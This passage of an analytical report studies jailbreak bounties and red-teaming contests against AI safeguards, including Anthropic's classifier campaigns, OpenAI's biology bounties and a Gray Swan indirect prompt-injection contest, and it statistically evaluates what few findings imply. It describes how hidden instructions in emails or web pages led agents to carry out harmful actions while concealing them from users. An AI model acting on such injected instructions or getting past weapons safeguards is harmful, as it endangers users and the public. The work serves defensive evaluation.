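Nobody passed all eight levels of the challenge in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed them all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one entry was a universal jailbreak, another was borderline, and the other two did not meet its criteria for a universal jailbreak.

If the challenge had ended after five days, it would have been, like the 2024 test, a long search that found no universal jailbreak. The successes may have come late partly because participants had to clear the levels in order. Participants may also have needed a few days to learn how the system behaved, and the prizes, which Anthropic announced only on 5 February, may have helped.

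We can't tell which of the differences between the tests mattered most. The 2025 system was more permissive and covered fewer questions, and its participants could test an idea on the grader and adjust it straight away. Each of these would make success more likely. The number of hours can't explain the result, because by the best estimates the failed search took more hours than the successful one.

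Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no grader and could check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them. However, real attackers can keep trying for longer than a week.

Anthropic's chart of the challenge shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the count of 339 participants seems to leave out everyone who tried and passed nothing. If so, the share of all entrants who cleared the final level was lower than 4 in 339, or 1.2%. Bounty records similarly leave out searchers who never find a flaw.

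Grading errors made little difference. The grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

### Four later campaigns with the attempts counted

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invite-only bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May 2025, participants moved to a new program for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks seen on social media or public forums, so it could learn what people who had never joined a bounty had found.

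Cunningham and colleagues report results from four campaigns against successive versions of the classifiers. The first two campaigns are probably the 2025 bounties, since they involved the same models. The previous-generation system checked the user's input and the model's output separately. The single-classifier system checked the output in the context of the input. The two-stage system did the same with less computation by first screening all traffic with a small model, and the production system replaced that small model with a check on the main model's internal activity.

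Each campaign used eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call a find "high-risk" if it answers more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk finds | Attempts per find | Hours to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 27 on average, for the four that answered all eight questions |
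| Single-classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 100, for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 33 on average, for all five |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 30 |

The attempts counted are queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This rule should make the counts more meaningful by excluding people who were probably using their free access for other purposes, but it could also exclude a skilled participant who rarely triggered a refusal.

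Finds per attempt fell with each new system, though the single-classifier and two-stage systems had almost the same rate. The number of finds is also small. At the previous-generation system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk finds on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if finds were independent. The production system may well be stronger, but one find against 13 is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

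Anthropic also changed the rules before the two-stage campaign. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, moved money from partial successes to universal jailbreaks, and paid extra for more detailed answers. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading checklists, to practise on. These changes should have helped participants find serious jailbreaks. But queries also no longer used up a limited stock of credits. If people then sent more throwaway queries, finds per attempt would fall even if the safeguards had not improved.

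Participants reported their own hours to discovery, and the figures cover only those who succeeded. In the production campaign, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that all participants spent a total of 1,736 hours. The one who succeeded spent 30, less than 2% of the total. A company trying to repeat the find should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours, unless it knew in advance who would succeed.

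Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest time to a first high-risk find for any of the four systems. Comparing the systems this way is unfair because the quickest of 13 finds will usually come sooner than a single find, even if all of them are equally hard to make. They prefer finds per attempt as their main measure because the other figures depend more on how much searching took place.

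### Outside experts succeeded where the bounty crowd had not

No participant in the two-stage campaign found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions, despite 569,000 attempts and a top reward of $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with "substantial effort and automated tools".

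The footnote gives no count of the experts, their hours or their attempts. Elsewhere, Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI testing bodies (UK AISI and US CAISI) and the research group FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system, but they don't say who made these finds. So we can't tell whether the experts were more efficient than the bounty participants or tried harder.

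Either way, this is the clearest case in the jailbreak records of a crowd missing something that others could find. It resembles the invented website where each kind of researcher can find only some of the hard flaws. More attempts by the same participants might eventually have found a universal jailbreak, but people with other skills and tools found one while the bounty had still produced none. A larger prize might not have helped if the people who could have won it already worked for a testing organisation.

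Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that no one testing the production system has yet discovered a universal jailbreak. That system had about a third as many bounty attempts as the two-stage one. Anthropic does not report how much time outside experts have spent on it, which would be the most useful figure to have given the earlier result.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

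OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties for questions about biological weapons, the first two of which also covered chemical ones. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened the series in July 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened the next April:

| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
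|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI requires a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question from a new chat. Since the GPT-5 round, the prompt also must not trigger OpenAI's moderation. Anthropic is less strict and accepts a strategy that participants can adapt somewhat to each question. In the two 2025 rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered with several different prompts.

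The first three rounds promised the main prize only to the first person to succeed, so people had little reason to look for a second universal jailbreak. Anthropic's bounties instead paid for each report according to how many questions it answered, which produces more information about partial weaknesses.

In July 2026 OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 round into a standing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). That is half of the $100,000 base maximum OpenAI offers for exceptional security flaws in its software. The program accepts applications continuously, and the models in scope will change as OpenAI releases new ones.

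The results of these bounties are undisclosed. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first two rounds explicitly covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's announcements do not include the number of participants or attempts in earlier rounds, or whether anyone won. The increase from $25,000 to $50,000 could therefore mean that the smaller reward had attracted too few serious attempts, or equally that participants had found valuable jailbreaks and OpenAI wanted more.

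An outsider who knows only that OpenAI ran a bounty can't tell whether participants spent ten hours or 10,000 on failed attempts. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they don't apply to the number of people who looked for one. OpenAI could publish hours, attempts and successes, as Anthropic has done, without describing how any jailbreak works.

### A contest with thousands of successes

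Other AI developers have paid for attacks on their models through shared contests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the Arena, an online platform where people compete to break safeguards for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of one such contest, whose sponsors included AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

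The contest tested indirect prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI model judged the reply.

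In three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a prize pool of $40,000. They asked for a verdict on 67,634 of these attempts, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

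These rates are far higher than the one high-risk find in 198,000 attempts in Anthropic's production campaign. About 1 contest attempt in 100 succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both sets of results, and that is roughly 2,000 times the campaign's rate. The gap is little evidence that either figure is wrong, because they measure different things. A contest success needed only one harmful action in one scenario, whereas a high-risk find had to answer at least six of eight questions about weapons. Gray Swan had also asked the developers to switch off any extra filters, while Anthropic's campaign was a test of such filters.

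Contestants could also read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks of this kind. They also warn that even a low success rate matters if an agent reads thousands of outside documents a day.

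The 50 most active people, about 11% of participants, accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. Success was much more concentrated than in the software bounties that Ellis and colleagues studied, where the top 7% earned 39% of the bounties. One reason may be that a contest counts every success, so someone with a good method can repeat it hundreds of times, while a software company would pay for it only once.

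Because of this concentration, the contest's 464 participants may also have tried far fewer than 464 independent approaches. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many people attacked a model and how often the attacks succeeded, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain the differences in success rate between models.

### Why successes kept pace with attempts

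For every model in the contest, the cumulative number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. In software, by contrast, finds become rarer as searching continues. The difference comes mostly from what the contest counted.

Nobody repaired the models during the contest. In a software bounty, a repair normally removes a flaw from the search, so each new find must be a different flaw. In the contest, an attack that worked once could work again, and participants could reuse it in other scenarios or on other models. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, so an attack counted as new if a single word was changed.

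On the invented website with 10 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, returns are constant if one counts every sighting of a flaw, but diminish steeply if one counts each flaw only once. If nobody repairs anything, researchers come across flaws about 55 times in the first 100 researcher-weeks and another 55 times in the next 100. But they find about 15 different flaws in the first 100 researcher-weeks and only five more in the second.

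The contest's figures follow a similar pattern. About 1,700 of the roughly 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, an average of 45 successes for each of the 37 scenarios. Once every scenario had been broken, further attempts could add successes but no newly broken scenarios, so by that measure returns fell to zero.

Scenarios are only a rough measure of distinct weaknesses, because one weakness can affect many of them. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks and found one group with 63 successes, all from the same person, across 21 scenarios and nine models. A bounty program that merged reports with a common cause might have counted them as one finding, or as nine if each developer had to make its own fix.

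Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on other research in which training AI agents on more prompt injection attacks left them easier to hijack. A larger collection of attacks may mostly repeat the same one, so its size is a poor guide to how much a developer has learned.

Other features of the contest could also have kept the line straight. Gray Swan released the scenarios in waves, which gave participants fresh targets partway through, much as new code adds new flaws to a website. Participants also learned during the contest. Several models' curves became steeper between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective attack and began reusing it. Improving skill could hide a shrinking supply of new weaknesses, and the totals don't separate these effects.

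The straight line still implies a continuing risk for anyone who leaves a model unrepaired. An attacker can usually use any attack that works, even an old one, and these results give no sign that successes become scarcer with use. They don't measure how quickly people would find new weaknesses if developers fixed each one as it came in. A contest could measure that by grouping similar attacks and plotting the number of groups against attempts, or by updating the models between rounds.

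### A contest where the curve flattened

HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran an event in September 2025 that produced the opposite curve. Participants had ten days to solve 11 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal protected data. Solutions came fastest in the first 48 hours and then gradually levelled off (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*).

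Here each participant could score only once per challenge, so the easier challenges soon ran out of people who had yet to solve them, even though the AI systems were as vulnerable as before. Because the scoring rule largely determines the shape of both curves, the flattening here is no better as evidence of diminishing returns than Gray Swan's straight line is as evidence against them.

The event is more useful as evidence about differences in skill. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all 11. Of those 217 solvers, 98% (213) solved the first challenge, but only 34% (74) solved the last. Among the 124 people who had solved ten or more challenges, 73 solved the last one. Only one of the other 93 did, and half of those 93 never tried it.

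A sponsor who wanted to test the hardest safeguard thus had far fewer useful searchers than sign-ups. As in Anthropic's public challenge, the 98% rate also leaves out everyone who solved nothing. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the first challenge and 15% solved the last, though many of the others may never have tried.

### Larger prizes and a smaller pool of testers

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, again on indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the pool in the earlier contest. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. It also runs private arenas for AI developers, where selected participants sign non-disclosure agreements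 and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have become much harder to break since the Arena opened in September 2024. In the first contest, participants broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but usually no more than about a day. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

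Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The Arena's Discord community has about 15,000 members, and he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people interested. The 464 participants in the earlier contest would be about 3% of that community, so its size, like the software platforms' registration figures, is a poor guide to the number of active searchers.

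A shrinking pool of attackers makes future results harder to interpret. If a contest records fewer successes than the one before, the safeguards may have improved or the best attackers may have stayed away. Larger prizes should bring some of them back, but nobody has measured how rewards affect jailbreak discoveries, as Wang and colleagues did for flaws in Google's software. Gray Swan is also trying to train new people, with beginners' challenges between contests and a route into paid testing work. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

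Gray Swan reuses attacks from its contests to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 Arena challenges and 8.5 million test conversations. In November 2026, the company reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chance against Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%. If the attacks came from contests against older models, these rates could understate how often people would succeed by adapting their attacks to the new ones.

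## What few findings say about everyone who did not take part

A jailbreak bounty usually has at most a few hundred participants, while billions of people use general-purpose AI systems, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*. If the participants find little, they may have been unlucky, or other people may be better at finding jailbreaks. Statistics can limit how much of the result luck could explain, but the difference between participants and everyone else matters more and is harder to measure.

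### The rule of three

Suppose each hour of searching has the same small chance *r* of producing a universal jailbreak, whatever happens in the other hours. The chance that *n* hours produce none is:

chance of no finds = (1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*)

The chance of finding nothing falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If the true rate *r* were above 3/*n*, the search would have found something more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate after a search with no finds, and call this the rule of three.

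Participants in the production campaign that Cunningham and colleagues describe spent an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that answered all eight questions. This puts the upper bound on the discovery rate at 3/1,736 per hour, or about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, which is more than 14 weeks of full-time work. That is only an upper limit, and the result fits just as well with one per 50,000 hours or none at all.

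The same rule works for attempts or people:

| Search that found no universal jailbreak | Amount of searching | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Production campaign | 1,736 hours | One per 580 hours |
| Production campaign | 198,000 attempts | One per 66,000 attempts |
| 2024 test | 4,720 hours | One per 1,570 hours |
| 2024 test | 183 active participants | One per 61 participants |

The last row is much less reassuring than the others. The 183 participants spent about 26 hours each, so up to one in 61 people like them might succeed in that time. Among 10,000 such people, as many as 164 might succeed.

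The rule also assumes that the chance of success stays constant, but Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 suggests that it can rise. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, which took up about 2,640 of the participants' 3,700 hours if they spread their effort evenly over the week. The upper bound was then one pass per 880 hours, or 1.2 expected passes in the last two days. Four entrants passed in those two days. Even at that rate, four or more would pass only about 3% of the time. Unless much of the effort came late, the chance of success probably rose during the week, and a short bounty can end before that happens.

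### Has the newest system improved?

At the previous-generation system's rate of 13 high-risk finds in 695,000 attempts, the production campaign's 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, not one. If finds are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

chance of *k* finds = e^(−3.7) × 3.7^*k* ÷ *k*!

If the new system were no better than the old one, there would be a 2.5% chance of no finds and a 9.1% chance of one, so the chance of a result this good would be about 12%.

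That calculation treats the old rate as exact, although 13 finds are a small sample too. The last column of this table allows for the uncertainty in both campaigns:

| Comparison | Finds expected at the older rate | Actual finds | Chance of so few, older rate exact | Chance of so few, older rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production against previous-generation | 3.7 | 1 | 12% | 15% |
| Production against two-stage | 1.7 | 1 | 48% | 51% |
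| All three newer systems against previous-generation | 18.6 | 8 | 0.5% | 4.5% |

There is fairly good evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break than the previous generation, but almost none that the production system is harder to break than the two-stage one. The production system costs about an eighth as much to run, so matching the two-stage system would be an achievement. The 95% interval for the production system's rate of finds runs from less than a hundredth of the previous generation's rate to 1.8 times that rate.

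The changed rules make the comparison with the previous generation even harder to interpret. If the new questions were harder, the newer safeguards look better than they are. The systems also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The two-stage and production campaigns are the fairest pair to compare because they shared the revised rules, and there was no clear difference between them.

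### Why 198,000 attempts are not 198,000 trials

All these chances hold only if attempts are independent, but 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours is one every 32 seconds. Nobody has new ideas that often, so most of the attempts must have been retries, small variations or the output of a script.

The hours have a similar problem, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated them from usage logs by counting the five-minute periods in which each participant was active. A script running overnight could add eight hours when nobody was thinking about the task, and time spent planning an attack away from the computer isn't counted. Calibrating the logs against participants' own reports should correct some of this.

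In their prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single person, and together those four accounted for 98 successes. An analyst who treated these successes as independent would greatly overstate how much they reveal about other people.

The same problem could invalidate the comparison between Anthropic's systems. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people made the 13 finds against the previous-generation system. If five people did, we would expect 5 × 198 ÷ 695 = 1.4 people to succeed in the production campaign, and the chance of one or none succeeding would be about 58%, not 12%.

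Dependence between attempts also weakens the evidence from a search that finds nothing. If 60 people each try three different approaches, each of which either works or doesn't, and all 180 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is one in 60 approaches. The bound doesn't change if the same people spend another 1,000 hours rewording those approaches. It falls only if they think of new ones or new people join.

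Successive campaigns may also share participants, so they are not necessarily separate samples of the public. Anthropic, for example, moved people from one bounty to the next in May 2025.

### How participants differ from everyone else

In this table, a bounty "overstates" the danger if other people would succeed less often than its participants did, and "understates" it if they would succeed more often:

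| | Bounty participants | People outside the bounty | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and skill | Selected, often experienced | Mostly unskilled, with a few exceptional experts | Overstates for the typical user, understates for the best |
| Help | Practice questions, grading, sometimes a description of the system | None of these | Overstates |
| Monitoring | Free to trigger thousands of refusals | May lose their accounts | Overstates |
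| Reward | Up to $35,000 at Anthropic or $50,000 at OpenAI | Nothing for most, possibly far more for a serious attacker | Either |
| Confidentiality | Often bound to secrecy | Can share methods | Understates |
| Time | Often a fixed period | As long as the model is available | Understates |
| Tools | Whatever participants bring | Includes well-funded teams with automated tools | Understates for those teams |

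According to Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic chose participants for the 2024 test based on their available time, experience with such testing and ethical judgement. People chosen this way should do much better than random users, but a very large population can contain people whom even careful selection will probably miss.

If one user in a million could find a universal jailbreak within a month, a service with 100 million users would have 100 such people, though most of them would never try. A bounty with 200 randomly chosen users would have a 0.02% chance of including even one. If vetting made each participant 1,000 times as likely to be one of these people, that chance would rise to 18%, leaving an 82% chance that the bounty included none of them.

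Monitoring is probably the strongest reason to think the bounties overstate the danger. The production system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so every participant above the 5% cut-off for counting attempts had a refusal rate at least 100 times the normal rate. A developer could easily spot such an account. An attacker might spread the work over many accounts, but that takes effort and leaves its own traces.

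The rewards are large only for the winners. Anthropic's maximum of $35,000, spread over the 1,736 hours of the production campaign, comes to about $20 an hour, and many security professionals could earn more elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that participants in the 2024 test earned their reward for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. Someone who wants a weapon would keep looking. But most people who might misuse a model would not spend weeks on it however much they were paid, so whether a bounty understates or overstates what attackers would find depends on which attackers the developer is worried about.

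Secrecy terms keep some capable people out. A non-disclosure agreement like OpenAI's is unattractive to anyone who wants to publish or become known for the work. Applicants to OpenAI's program must also give their name and affiliation. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three let reporters stay anonymous, though nine allowed public disclosure. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know some of the reporting channels existed.

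Secrecy also stops participants from building on one another's work. Outside a bounty, one person can publish a jailbreak and thousands can copy it, so a low success rate per person is not very reassuring if the same jailbreak works for everyone.

Time limits are the easiest difference to remove. Testing in the GPT-5.5 program ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI has since made the program continuous.

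### What outsiders found in Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 is a useful test of what a bounty with few findings predicts. XOOMAR, a technology blog, reports that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 hours gives a 95% upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of searching.

Soon after Fable 5 launched, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the output had not come from Fable 5 and the rest was general information already in public sources. Anthropic also distinguished between getting past the model's own refusals, which it called a longstanding weakness of nearly all such models, and getting past the separate classifiers. Pliny and Anthropic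 partly disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak, so a count of "jailbreaks" on social media can't be compared directly with a count from a bounty.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored access on 1 July.

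Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other widely available models were equally capable. If so, Amazon's report doesn't contradict the results of the bounty, which was for universal jailbreaks. But anyone who had concluded from the bounty that outsiders would find nothing of consequence would have been badly wrong. The consequences also depended on how the government reacted, which no bounty could have measured.

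### Repairing a model and repairing software

A software patch usually removes one flaw and leaves the rest of the program much as it was. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Decoder. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Such a repair can turn away honest users, which a software patch usually doesn't, so model developers have a reason to stop short of the strictest one.

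Blocking 99% of cases can still leave a determined attacker with a good chance of succeeding. If each new wording independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real wordings resemble one another, so the chance is probably lower, and monitoring might stop the attacker well before the 300th try.

One model update can block many different attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest. About 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Part of the difference arises because contestants had designed some of the attacks against the older model. Even so, few software repairs could stop hundreds of attacks that nobody had reported individually to the developer. However, about 430 of the attacks still worked on the newer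 model.

Models from different companies can also share a weakness. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The maintainers of a shared software library can fix a flaw with one patch for everyone to install, but each AI developer has to train its own defence. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations rarely pass on the reports they receive, so the person who finds a shared weakness has to report it to each developer separately.

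Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Reviewers can raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. They also score how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the highest score if it is already public. A confidential jailbreak's severity rating can therefore rise as soon as the technique becomes public, even if the model hasn't changed.

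Updates also make old searches less informative. If a block of code hasn't changed for five years, five years of searching still count as evidence about it. Participants in the 2024 test spent 4,720 hours on a system that Anthropic never released, and those hours provide only indirect evidence about its successors.

### Which lessons from software carry over

In both software bounties and the jailbreak records, a small share of people make a large share of the finds, and new kinds of searchers find things that the existing crowd missed. Amazon's researchers and the experts who broke the two-stage system are examples of these new searchers.

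It is much less clear that jailbreak finds come early and then decline. Anthropic has not published dates for the finds in its four campaigns, and the late passes in the February 2025 challenge may not be typical.

The closest thing to a test of the effect of rewards came when Anthropic raised its maximum reward by 40% between the single-classifier and two-stage campaigns. Finds per attempt hardly changed, but so much else changed at the same time that the larger reward could still have had a real effect. The low elasticities at Google and on HackerOne are a weak guide to how rewards affect jailbreak finds, because a universal jailbreak has more in common with Google's rare top-tier flaws, for which the response to rewards was much larger.

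No one has published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks either. The two-stage campaign produced five high-risk finds. If each used a different method, Good-Turing estimation suggests that the next find would very probably use a new one too. If all five were versions of one method, there may be few other methods that these participants could find.

### Costly for most people, possible for a few

A well-paid bounty with few finds is useful evidence that attacks take a lot of work. Even at the upper bound, people like the participants in the production campaign would need 580 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with free access and no risk of a ban. Very few people who are merely curious or angry will work full-time for 14 weeks on something that may fail. Dependence between attempts makes the figure less certain, but it would have to be too high by a factor of ten or more for a casual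 attacker to have a good chance in a week or two.

Tests by experts also suggest that jailbreaks are getting harder to find. AISI, the British government's AI testing body, reports that finding jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. This measures skilled people's effort directly, so it is better evidence of rising difficulty than the small differences between Anthropic's campaigns.

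AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a bounty in which nobody succeeds is poor evidence that a system can't be jailbroken. It is weak evidence about what a rare expert could do, and weaker still about a well-funded team, because such people may never have applied. The bounty is most informative about attackers who resemble its participants and work alone. Once someone publishes a working method, others can use it with almost no effort or money until the developer fixes the flaw, so protection also depends on how quickly the developer notices.

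### What a developer would have to publish

To support the claim that attacks are costly, a program needs to release more than the number of successful reports:

| What to publish | What outsiders could then work out |
|---|---|
| Participants, hours and attempts, with the spread of hours per person | How many separate people really tried |
| How many people made the finds, and how many different methods they used | Whether the finds are independent, and how likely the next one is to be new |
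| The hours already spent when each find came | Whether finds were slowing or participants were still learning |
| Participants' experience, tools and help from the developer | Which attackers they resemble |
| Rewards, grading thresholds and any changes to the questions | Whether two campaigns are comparable |
| Time spent and finds made by outside experts on the same system | How much the bounty crowd missed |
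| Results of new attacks on the repaired system | Whether close variants still work |
| Jailbreaks discovered in ordinary use | Whether the bounty's forecast was right |

For Anthropic's systems, the outside experts' hours matter most, because a system that nobody outside the bounty has seriously attacked may only look stronger.

A developer could also get a much cleaner comparison by keeping the old system available during the next bounty and randomly assigning participants to the old or new one, with the same questions and rewards. Even then, if the old rate were exactly 13 finds in 695,000 attempts, the new system would need about 254,000 attempts with at most one find for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a few people made most of the finds, the comparison would need more people as well as more attempts.
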